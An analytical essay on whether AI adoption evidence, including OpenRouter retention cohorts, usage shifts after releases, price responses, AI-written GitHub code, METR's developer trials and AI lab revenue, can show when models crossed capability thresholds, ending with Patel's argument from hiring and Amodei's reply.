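OpenRouter sells access to hundreds of models through a single connection, so developers can switch models by editing one line of code. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. The researchers had the time, model and token counts of each request, but not the text. For subject matter, they relied on OpenRouter, which runs about 0.25% of prompts through a Google text classifier.

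They grouped users by the month in which they first used a given model, and followed the share who used it again in each later month. Most cohorts shrank quickly. The exceptions included people who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, about 40% of whom were still active in month five. (In an essay on the same data, Aubakirova (2025), in *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect*, puts Gemini's figure at almost 35%.)

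Aubakirova and colleagues propose that these cohorts form because developers try each new model on tasks that no earlier model could do. When a model succeeds, they build their systems around it and stay. People who arrive later are mostly trying things out, so they leave. If so, a cohort that stays would mark "a workload class that transitions from infeasible to possible", which is a capability threshold, and the month it joined would be when the threshold was crossed. If every cohort leaves equally fast, as with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, the model presumably did nothing new.

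Three of the five authors work for OpenRouter, and the other two work for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. Both firms benefit if people treat OpenRouter's data as a guide to which models will last.

The study also found that programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to over 50% late in the year. This fits the surge in coding revenue, but token share exaggerates the growth in programming use because programming prompts had become three to four times as long as general ones. If both kinds of prompt had started out at the same length and programming had stayed at 11% of requests, the longer prompts alone would have raised its share of tokens to about 30%. The 11% figure is also uncertain, because OpenRouter had consistent topic labels only from May 2025.

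### Other reasons for a cohort to stay

GPT-4o mini is the hardest case for this explanation. Its July 2024 launch cohort stands out more than any other in the study, while all its later cohorts left quickly. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that a model can win such users only while people see it as being at the frontier, but GPT-4o mini was never at the frontier. OpenAI was already selling the larger GPT-4o, and *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) classes GPT-4o mini as "fast & cheap", not state of the art. Its users more likely stayed because it did simple work cheaply enough to make automating that work worthwhile. If so, their retention reflects an economic threshold and isn't evidence that models could do anything new.

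Users may also stay because leaving is inconvenient. Aubakirova and colleagues note that once a developer has built data pipelines and habits around a model, switching takes money and effort. They treat this difficulty as a result of the good fit, but a developer who has built on a mediocre model faces the same expense and effort.

*When the Model Retires* (2026) shows how strong this inertia can be in open-source applications whose AI model was shut down by its developer. In 85 projects that faced at least two shutdowns, 73% of the changes to a new model came only after the shutdown, and the projects switched no more promptly the second time. Across 2,236 changes that named the new model, only 8% moved to a different provider. Such an application would count as a loyal user until the shutdown, even though nobody had checked whether the model was still a good choice.

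The Gemini cohort has a further problem, which is that developers had more than two months to try the model before June. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and Fradkin reports that OpenRouter offered it free, with limits on use, a few days later. If the June cohort consists of people who first used the finished version that month, many of them may already have tested the experimental version and decided to keep using the model. Those who were only curious could have tried it and left before they were counted, which would raise retention regardless of the model's capability.

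The first people to use a model may also differ from those who come later. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) tracked users for twelve weeks after they first tried a model and found that retention was higher throughout among experienced users. If experienced users are also the first to try a new release, launch cohorts will have higher retention than later ones even when the release adds no new capabilities.

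The later Gemini cohorts have not had the same chance to last as the June cohort. The data end in November 2025, five months after June, so hardly any of them can have been followed for as long. Users who joined in the autumn could also choose newer models in their first weeks, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gained share rapidly from the end of September.

Most importantly, Aubakirova and colleagues never compare their cohorts with an independent measure of capability. Their reasoning is circular, because they infer a breakthrough from retention and then use it to explain that retention. A better test would be to identify in advance the models that did clearly better on some kind of task, then check whether their launch cohorts stayed longer than those of equally publicized models at similar prices. The results might be mixed, since DeepSeek struggled to form a stable cohort even though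 its models processed 14 trillion tokens in a year, more than any other open family.

### How quickly work moves to a new model

Customers' spending shifts away from frontier models within months of release. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reconstructs OpenRouter's weekly traffic from February 2024 to October 2026 and follows 62 frontier versions, defined as models in the top tenth for capability at release. Starting from its fourth week on sale, the median version lost half its revenue share within 12 weeks and three quarters within 20. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held over 80% of revenue on the platform in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

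This is compatible with 40% of users staying for five months, because a single request is enough to count a user as active. A developer who moves 95% of their work to a newer model but leaves one script running on the old one still counts as retained. Such residual use seems to be common. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of company accounts on Microsoft's Azure cloud used more than one model in a month by mid-2025, but that most of these sent over 90% of their usage to just one. Among 170 active users of chat assistants surveyed in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82% used at least two.

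Measuring retention separately for each model can also count satisfied customers as lost. A programmer who moves from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 drops out of the 3.5 cohort, even though they need AI for coding as much as before. Tracking whether the same people keep using any model for a given kind of work would better show whether models have become good enough for it.

Zhang and colleagues also examined model use within 277 applications. A new frontier version became one of an application's ten most-used models a median of one week after reaching the platform, and its share of the application's usage peaked after about four weeks. A better model can therefore reach an existing product's users within weeks, whereas StackBlitz needed 94 days to build Bolt.new. But applications swap models after almost every good release, so a quick swap shows only that the new model was better or cheaper than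 the old one, which may already have been good enough.

How quickly a model version loses usage depends on the type of work. A frontier version's share of programming tokens halves in nine weeks, while in role-play it takes about seven months. Translation shows no measurable decline, partly because new versions are still gaining users there for much of their first year. Demirer and colleagues found that programming relies on the most capable models of any category and translation on the least capable. Users seem to stay longest where an older model already does the job and further improvement hardly matters. Long retention would then suggest that a model is well past the threshold rather than that it has just crossed it. This would explain why GPT-4o mini keeps its users and why coding, where the evidence for new thresholds is best, loses them faster than most categories.

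### New use or use moved from other models

Total use should rise if a release makes new work possible, but if it only does existing work better, use should shift to it from older models. Fradkin compared daily token counts before and after three releases in early 2025, and Demirer and colleagues extended the comparison to six releases, using the 20 days before and after each.

| Release on OpenRouter in 2025 | Position in the market | Effect on other leading models |
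|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February) | Fast and cheap | No visible fall |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February) | Frontier, $3 per million tokens sent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as 3.7 gained |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March and April) | Frontier, free at first | No sudden fall, though Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 levelled off |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fast and cheap | Little or no fall |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (May) | Frontier, about the same price as 3.7 | Claude 3.7 fell by about as much as Claude 4 gained |
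| Grok Code Fast 1 (August) | Fast and cheap, free in some coding tools | No visible fall |

The releases that most clearly increased usage were cheap or free. Only Grok Code Fast 1 was followed by an unusual jump in the platform's total traffic, and its developer, xAI, had arranged for the popular coding tool Roo Code to offer it for free. The increased usage looks much more like an effect of falling prices than of new abilities.

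In the retention study, Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that the May 2025 cohort had finally found a model for "previously impossible workloads". But if nearly all of Claude 4's early traffic came from Claude 3.7, most of that work was already possible. Some of those users may have begun harder tasks after upgrading, which token counts would not show. The simpler explanation is that committed Claude customers upgraded in the first month and kept using Claude.

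These before-and-after comparisons have no control group. Fradkin points out that a large application joining OpenRouter in the week of a release would look like new demand. The comparisons also cover only the immediate response of existing customers, because twenty days is far too short to build a product around a new model and find customers. They would have missed most of the new use that Claude 3.5 Sonnet made possible through Bolt.new.

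OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they are mostly application developers who chose a service that makes switching models easy. They don't include large companies with negotiated contracts or people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Zhang and colleagues expect companies to switch more slowly, while consumer products usually move everyone to the new model on the day of release.

### How usage responds to price

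To tell a capability threshold from an economic one, an analyst must know how much extra use a price cut alone would have produced. Aubakirova and colleagues plotted the price of each model on OpenRouter against its total use and found an almost flat line. Models that cost 10% less had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and they concluded that demand hardly responds to price.

The plot can't support this conclusion, because the more expensive models are also better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash but was used about 1.5 times as much. Claude's quality attracted users while its price put them off, and these effects largely cancel out in a comparison across models.

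Demirer and colleagues got around this by comparing companies that sell the same open model at different prices, so that quality is nearly constant. Across 32,539 daily observations, a 10% lower price was associated with about 5.5% more use when they controlled only for the date, and about 11% more when they compared prices within each model. Total use must respond less than this, at least in the short run, because much of a seller's gain is use taken from others selling the same model, and OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper sellers.

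Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two thirds with Opus 4.5. If the flat line measured demand, the cut would have increased use by about 7%, and an analyst could credit almost any surge to the better model. By the estimate from identical models, the price cut alone would have more than tripled use. The actual effect for Opus probably lies between the two.

### AI-written code on GitHub

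AI-written code that programmers keep is another sign of usefulness, whichever product they used and whether or not they paid. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated how much of the code on GitHub came from AI between 2019 and 2024. To train a classifier, they collected functions that people had written, mostly from 2018, before capable models existed. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. Given one human and one AI function, the classifier correctly identifies which is which about 96% of the time.

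A study of 31 million Python functions found that by December 2024, AI had written about 30% of the functions US developers contributed. The share was 24% in Germany, 23% in France, 22% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. German and American programmers could use the same models from almost the same day, so capability can't explain the gap. An analyst who dated a threshold to the month in which AI's share reached 25% would have found one in the United States but not in Germany.

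The US series rises abruptly after the Copilot preview in 2021, the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, and the release of GPT-4 and its rivals in 2023. This is good evidence that releases can change what programmers do within months. But ChatGPT was a convenient free product built on an older model, so the jump after its launch doesn't show when the model itself arrived.

Daniotti and colleagues report no similar jump after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although their data continue for six months after its release. A programmer who moved from Copilot to Cursor that summer would have been using AI both before and after the switch, and the classifier doesn't distinguish between a function that AI completed and one that an agent wrote unaided. Few people who can't code contribute Python to open-source projects, so Bolt.new's customers would hardly appear in the data. Although the series can show when programmers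 began to accept AI-written code, it could easily miss when AI became able to build an application without them.

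## Adoption that rises without a matching gain in usefulness

Using adoption to date capability thresholds assumes that people keep paying only for what works. Some surges in adoption clearly don't fit that assumption, because the product was famous or free and many of its users soon left. It is harder to tell whether the users who stayed and paid were getting more done, since they may not know themselves.

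### Fame, free access and a new interface

AutoGPT, a free program released at the end of March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4, let GPT-4 split a goal into steps and work through them with little human input. Within about a month it had over 100,000 stars on GitHub, which are public bookmarks that users add with one click. Many people who tried it found that it got stuck in loops and ran up a bill for tokens, and most of the interest was gone within months. On GAIA, a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks published that November, AutoGPT solved fewer than one in six of the easiest problems, while people solved over nine in ten. Anyone could have found out sooner that the program was less useful than its popularity suggested by spending an afternoon giving it ten ordinary tasks. The star count would not have revealed this, because hardly anyone removes a star from a project they have stopped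 using.

ChatGPT reached a million users in five days and, by a widely quoted estimate, 100 million in two months. This growth was misleading only about when the capability threshold was crossed, because the underlying model was months older. People found ChatGPT useful and kept using it, so even good retention figures would have dated the threshold to November 2022, when it launched. A careful reader of the launch post could have corrected the date on the first day. An analyst could have checked how much the extra training on conversations had added by putting the same questions to ChatGPT and to the older models OpenAI already sold to developers.

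The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and a week later its free app topped Apple's US download chart. R1 reasons at length before it answers, and it scored about as well as OpenAI's o1. Paying customers had been able to use a preview version of o1 since September. DeepSeek crossed an economic threshold by offering R1 free to people who would not pay for o1. An analyst who treated the downloads as evidence of a new ability would have dated that ability about four months late, but could have corrected the error immediately because DeepSeek published R1's scores next to o1's.

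### Customers who left the app builders

The app builders are a harder case because their customers paid. Web traffic to these products peaked in May and June 2025. Barclays analysts estimated that by September, visits had fallen about 40% at Lovable, over 60% at Vercel's v0 and more than a quarter at Bolt.new. Yet Lovable announced $100 million in annualized revenue in July and $200 million in November. Many visitors are curious people who never pay, so the fall in traffic showed that the publicity was fading but was weak evidence about paying customers.

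In an early 2026 interview with Asplund, Bolt.new's Eric Simons said the launch had brought in hundreds of thousands of paying customers "from all walks of life". The company spent the first half of 2025 finding out whether it could build a business on consumers and decided against it, mainly because people making side projects and personal apps left so quickly. Product and development teams stayed about as long as business customers normally do, and the company concentrated on them from the third quarter. These teams still supplied only about a quarter of revenue at the time of the interview, though Simons expected their share to pass half within the year. He gave no churn figures, and he has a reason to emphasize business customers, since investors usually prefer customers who stay.

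This kind of loss can go unnoticed in revenue figures for a long time, because revenue falls only when too few new customers arrive to replace those who leave. Suppose 100,000 people a month subscribe to a product at $20, and 30% of subscribers cancel each month. Half of any group has left after about two months, but the product still grows from 100,000 subscribers in the first month to 170,000 in the second and 294,000 in the sixth, when its annualized revenue is about $71 million. If only 5% cancelled each month, it would have 195,000 subscribers in the second month, and an outsider could easily attribute the difference to slower sign-ups.

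A company can see cancellations in the second month, but StackBlitz took about nine months from Bolt.new's launch to change direction, and it did not explain its reasons publicly until more than a year after the launch. If it had published cohort retention, the public could have seen the problem by early 2025.

Some customers cancel because they already have what they paid for, such as a wedding website. Simons also said that the cost of switching between app builders is zero, so some of the people Bolt.new lost presumably went to a rival that used the same models. Churn at one product is therefore weaker evidence that the models were not good enough than that customers had no continuing work for an app builder, which makes the early revenue a poor guide to market size.

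Business customers can also be slow to cancel products that disappoint them. Simons recalled that companies bought almost any software in 2021 and "mercilessly cut everything they weren't using" in 2022, and he worried that they might do the same with AI products. If a company stops using a product in the second month of a one-year licence, the vendor still counts revenue from it for ten more months.

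### A randomized trial with experienced programmers

Even a customer who renews every month may not be getting more done. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI made 16 programmers more productive between February and June 2025. The study was done for METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. The programmers regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour for work they wanted to do on these projects anyway.

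Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they could not use even AI autocomplete. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported how long each took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, AI could not make them look more productive by producing longer code or by splitting one job into several.

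The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the coin flips had happened to allow AI on slightly harder tasks, and the 19% corrects for that. The developers had expected AI to save time, and their forecasts imply that a task taking 100 minutes without AI would take 76 with it. After the study they put the figure at 80 minutes, when it was actually 119. Economists and machine learning experts whom METR asked for predictions were further off, at 61 and 62 minutes.

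Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent some of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. In the decision rule, V was small because an expert could do the task quickly by hand, and p was low because the models lacked information about the unwritten conventions of a large old project.

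The most common objection is that the developers were still learning Cursor, which only 44% had used before. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* points out that the one participant with over 50 hours of Cursor experience was 38% faster with AI, and quotes Willison's view that the study mainly captured a steep learning curve. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers who had used Cursor before, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Gains could begin after that, but one faster developer is very little evidence that they do. If Willison is right, new customers may pay for months before the tool saves them any time, in the hope that it eventually will.

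Cursor's annualized revenue was rising fast while the trial ran, and Asplund puts it at $500 million in May. The trial doesn't show that the typical Cursor customer was slower, because its sixteen specialists on huge codebases were not a random sample of Cursor's hundreds of thousands of customers. Becker and colleagues think AI may have made work on small new projects or in unfamiliar codebases much faster. But the trial does show that capable people can use a tool for months and sincerely but wrongly believe it saves them time.

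Such a mistake can easily persist because these tools have a low price. Someone who values their time at $150 an hour recovers Cursor's $20 monthly fee if it saves them eight minutes a month. A developer who did 20 two-hour tasks a month and was slowed down as much as in the trial would lose about seven and a half hours, worth over $1,100 at the same rate, but that loss would not appear on the bill.

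People may also have good reasons to pay for a tool that doesn't save time. Some participants found work with AI less tiring, and many kept using Cursor afterwards. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that experienced developers generally enjoy using agents as long as they stay in control of them, though they consider agents suitable for simple, well-described tasks and not complex ones.

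In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant disputes some readings of the trial but finds its result plausible, and is now less sure about feeling faster.

### The follow-up and the developers who stayed away

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, over 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new recruits took 4% less (METR, 2026). The confidence intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

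METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

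Withholding tasks that AI speeds up makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't affect the other six. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial measures a saving of 12.5%, and if they withhold all four, it measures no saving. METR therefore believes that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster.

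Developers' refusals to join METR's new trial are also adoption data. A developer who turns down twenty hours of paid work a month at METR's new rate of $50 an hour gives up $1,000, fifty times the price of a basic Cursor plan. That shows a much stronger preference for AI than a subscription does. But METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour, which reduced the income developers gave up by refusing, and the developers in the first trial had also been confident that AI saved them time. One of them, invited back, hesitated because "I really like using AI!" Unless such developers join the trial, it is hard to tell whether AI makes them faster or they just like using it.

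### Studies that found gains

Most studies of output at companies find that coding tools help. They often count merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project has accepted, usually after review by another programmer. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied companies that made Cursor's agent their default way of generating code. According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), 24 such organizations merged 39% more pull requests than eight similar ones that had not made the change. Companies did not undo significantly more changes soon afterwards, so the extra code was apparently not much worse. However, eight organizations are a small comparison group, and companies that adopt an agent early may differ from others in ways that also raise their output.

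*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, as they got access to Claude Code and the command-line version of Copilot. Engineers who took up the agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The gain lasted all four months, so novelty probably doesn't fully explain it. Microsoft sells Copilot, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

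*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects whose files contained settings for Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had no such settings. Most of the Cursor projects had added the settings between August 2024 and March 2025. In the first month, they added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% and code complexity rose by about 42%, and both stayed high.

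Messier code slows later work, but He and colleagues calculate that complexity would have had to triple to cancel the gain from Cursor. They think it more likely that many developers got excited, then frustrated, and stopped using it. Output did stay higher in months when a project's developers were still adjusting their Cursor settings. This looks like the app builders' churn, but in a tool for professionals. A revenue chart would have shown the excitement at once, but if new customers kept arriving, the departures would have appeared only as slower growth.

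The largest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's usage data for over 100,000 developers to track work from writing code to releasing software. Adopting autocomplete and then both interactive and autonomous agents led developers to change about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose 2.8-fold, but releases of finished software rose by only about 30%.

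Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain by the human work that each stage still needs, such as reviewing and testing. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A while human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and ρ depends on how easily that output can substitute for human effort. The best fit gives θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3. With these values, doubling the code raises the output of the next stage by 43% and of the one after by 25%. Even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. The model is a simplification, since people can shift their effort to wherever work piles up, but it shows how a tool can greatly increase the amount of code written while hardly changing what reaches users.

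The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings, did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. These figures exclude apps that people build only for themselves or their employer, and some of the new iPhone apps may gain users later.

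### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Users and period | Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 16 experts on their own projects, early 2025 | Time per task fixed in advance | 19% longer |
| METR | 57 open-source developers, from August 2025 | Time per task fixed in advance | 4% to 18% shorter, unreliable |
| He and colleagues | 806 open-source projects, mostly adopting August 2024 to March 2025 | Lines added | Large gain, gone after two months |
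| Sarkar, reported by LeadDev | 24 organizations, 2025 | Merged pull requests | 39% more |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Microsoft engineers, early 2026 | Merged pull requests | 24% more |
| Demirer and colleagues | Over 100,000 GitHub developers, 2022 to 2026 | Commits and releases | 180% and 30% more |

The studies conflict largely because they count different things. Suppose a developer used to finish ten two-hour tasks in a twenty-hour week. With AI, those tasks take 19% longer, but small fixes that were never worth the trouble now take half an hour each. If the developer spends four hours on small fixes and sixteen on the original kind of task, they finish eight fixes and almost seven tasks. They have merged nearly 50% more changes while completing a third less of their original work. Whether they got more done depends on the value of the fixes, which neither task times nor pull request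 counts measure.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, discusses the same problem at Anthropic. Its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding is half of a researcher's work and everything else stays the same, Kwa's simplest model implies 2.8 times as much research output (the square root of eight). But AI may write more lines of code to do the same thing. If it writes 1.83 times as many, a rough estimate from METR's first trial, the result falls to about 2.1. Kwa adds that people write barely useful programs because AI makes it easy or because it is fun. Kwa still thinks the researchers probably more than doubled their output, though colleagues at METR disagree.

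The studies' users also differ. In Demirer and colleagues' data, interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. METR's first participants had the least to gain because they were experts on code they had known for years. They also worked to the standards of mature projects, where code that runs but lacks tests and documentation isn't finished.

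The two large GitHub studies got different results partly because they used different comparison groups. In the Cursor study, He and colleagues compared Cursor projects with others in the same months, whose developers may well have used Copilot or ChatGPT, so they measured only what Cursor added. Demirer and colleagues compared adopters with developers a year earlier, before most of these tools existed, which captures more of AI's effect but may also include other changes. When they applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, commits appeared to rise 23%. That is far below the 109% for interactive agents, but it suggests how much of such an estimate could come from people adopting tools when they are about to be busy.

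The models also improved, and this matters most for dating a threshold. Demirer and colleagues tracked developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The effect on their commits levelled off under Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. These developers already had the product, so the spread of news can't explain the rise. Anthropic cut the price at the same time, which probably encouraged heavier use. Still, the rise and the change in METR's estimates for its returning developers make it likely that agents became useful for many experienced programmers during 2025, although they weren't worth using for some of them at the start of the year.

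Given that order of events, the revenue surge of early 2026 is better evidence of a threshold than Cursor's growth in early 2025. Both surges came from enthusiastic, paying customers, and revenue figures alone would not have shown the difference between them.

### What a payment can still show

We can still assume, more narrowly, that people keep paying for what they believe is worth the price. For a hobbyist, that may be enough to show that the model is useful. If a programmer prefers 119 easy minutes with AI to 100 hard minutes without it, they gain by using it, and the model has crossed a threshold for them. But a forecaster who wants to know how much AI speeds up software development would be badly misled if they treated that customer's subscription as evidence of a speedup. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* suggests that such customers may be common among professionals.

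Payments are better evidence when they are large and the payer can see the results. A company that spends thousands of dollars a month per programmer has a reason to check what it gets, while few people check what they get for $20. But in a company, the person who uses the tool usually doesn't pay for it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a Fortune report on a dashboard of AI use at Meta, where employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The highest-ranked user averaged 281 billion, which could have cost more than $1.4 million at list prices. An AI company's revenue rises with such use whether or not the work was worth doing.

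At Microsoft, engineers were also much more likely to try the new Copilot tool if people around them already used it. The odds of trying it were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager used it as when none did. The odds of still using it regularly in the first two weeks were only 66% higher. Colleagues' use was therefore more strongly associated with first use than with continued use, though it was associated with both. Engineers who had used the older Copilot were more likely to try the new tool but somewhat less likely to keep using it.

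The number of changes programmers merge is also an incomplete measure of how useful an AI coding tool is to a company. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 the developers' individual gains had lasted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. A manager who sees only the merged changes may renew a contract for a tool that creates more work for other teams than it saves.

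Adoption can also fall without a loss in usefulness. Shortly after the Microsoft study ended, the company announced internally that it would withdraw Claude Code from most of its engineers within about a month and move them to its own Copilot tool. Anthropic would have lost the revenue from those engineers even though its model worked as well as before and the engineers who used such agents had been merging about a quarter more changes.

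## Capability that adoption does not show

Claude Code did not become less capable when Microsoft withdrew it from most of its engineers. If cases like this are rare, weak sales are good evidence that a model hasn't crossed a capability threshold, just as a surge in revenue is evidence that it has. In December 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a well-known argument for inferring a lack of capability from weak sales.

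### Patel's argument from hiring

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel asks why AI provides so little value outside coding. People often answer that new technologies spread slowly. Patel calls this answer "cope", slang for a comforting excuse.

Patel argues that companies should adopt an AI as capable as a person faster than they hire people. Companies hire all the time, even though they can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones and a bad choice is expensive. Such an AI would be much easier to take on. It could read a company's messages and documents in minutes and absorb what other copies had already learned there, and a customer who was happy with one copy could start another. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would pay trillions for AI that could do the same work. They pay far less, so Patel concludes that the models are nowhere near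 as capable as the workers.

The standard here is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Patel defines as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He also uses revenue to correct his own expectations. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It didn't, and he now thinks he underestimated how much of a job people learn by doing it. He gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn this. Patel argues that nobody would find it worthwhile to train a model on how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then train it again for that laboratory's next small task.

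Patel also quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who asks how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join an economy immediately, and says that AGI will be able to do the same. It would look for work itself instead of waiting for a manager to find a use for it. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), Byrnes defines AGI as a system that can found companies, do research and learn new skills on its own, and stresses that it doesn't exist yet.

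This comparison suggests that earlier technologies may be a poor guide. According to *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories, partly because owners had to redesign whole buildings to give each machine its own motor. An AI like the one Byrnes describes could do that redesigning itself. A comment under the same essay distinguishes tools that help a worker from technologies that replace one. The commenter had planned to commission ornamental capital letters for a website and expected this to take thousands of dollars and months of correspondence. Once image generators were good enough, he gave up on hiring artists that same night.

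Another commenter doubts that immigrants integrate so quickly, since hardly any get a senior job at a bank within weeks. IZA World of Labor's *Can immigrants ever earn as much as native workers?* describes labour migrants and refugees who never assimilate and end up marginalized. Byrnes chose the most employable immigrants, which is fair if AGI would resemble them. But even good hires often aren't very useful for their first few months, as Patel later remarked. A delay of that length matters a great deal to an analyst trying to match a surge to one of several models released in the same half-year, though it hardly bears on whether AGI exists.

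### The size of the gap

Patel puts the labs' revenue four orders of magnitude below knowledge workers' wages, but the gap is about three. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $30 billion in annualized revenue, compared with $30 trillion in wages. In the narrated version, *What are we scaling?* (2025), released three weeks later, Patel says only "orders of magnitude". The error doesn't affect his conclusion much, because a thousandfold gap is still very large.

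Patel notes that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value, so a model could match the typical worker and still bring in relatively little revenue. But typical workers also earn a lot in total. If the lower-paid half of knowledge workers earned a fifth of the $30 trillion, their wages would be $6 trillion, 200 times what the labs took in.

Price is a bigger problem for the argument, because competing AI companies might charge far less than a salary. If they did all knowledge work for a tenth of its current cost, they would earn $3 trillion a year. At a thousandth of the cost, they would earn $30 billion, about what the two labs were making. *parrotrobot's shortform* makes a similar point about farm machinery. Someone in 1800 who learned how little of the 2025 economy was devoted to it would wrongly conclude that it had never been important. We could not tell from the labs'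 revenue alone whether AI had taken over knowledge work in 2025. We know it had not, because companies were still paying the workers.

Patel expected models to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. Revenue is well ahead of that schedule. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion that quarter, bringing the two companies' combined revenue to an annual rate of $107 billion. If that rate only doubled each year, it would pass $200 billion in the summer of 2027. Growth could also be slower. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had not changed for two months.

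Someone who infers capability from revenue, as Patel does, should conclude that the models improved faster than he expected. But adoption may instead have grown faster, or the labs may have found better ways to charge for the models, and total revenue isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

### Amodei's reply

Patel put his argument to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that diffusion is real and doesn't come only from the models' limits. He said a developer at a large company can set up Claude Code as easily as one at a startup. But startups adopt such products many months before a large food company, for example, where a purchase needs many more approvals.

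Both companies can use the same model for the same kind of work, so most of the delay can't be due to missing capability. Some of it might be, since large companies tend to have old, complicated code, and METR's first trial found that early-2025 models slowed experts down on code like that.

Amodei described AI's capability as one fast exponential and its spread through the economy as another, which lags behind the first and is "not infinitely fast". He had a hunch that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one or two years. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, or five years later at the very most, though he doubted it would take that long.

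The uncertainty affects how much computing Anthropic buys, because it has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead. Amodei said that if Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of computing from the end of 2027 and then earned only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He therefore buys less than he would if he trusted revenue to keep growing tenfold each year. The head of an AI company benefits if people believe its models are better than their sales suggest, but has less reason to order too few computers.

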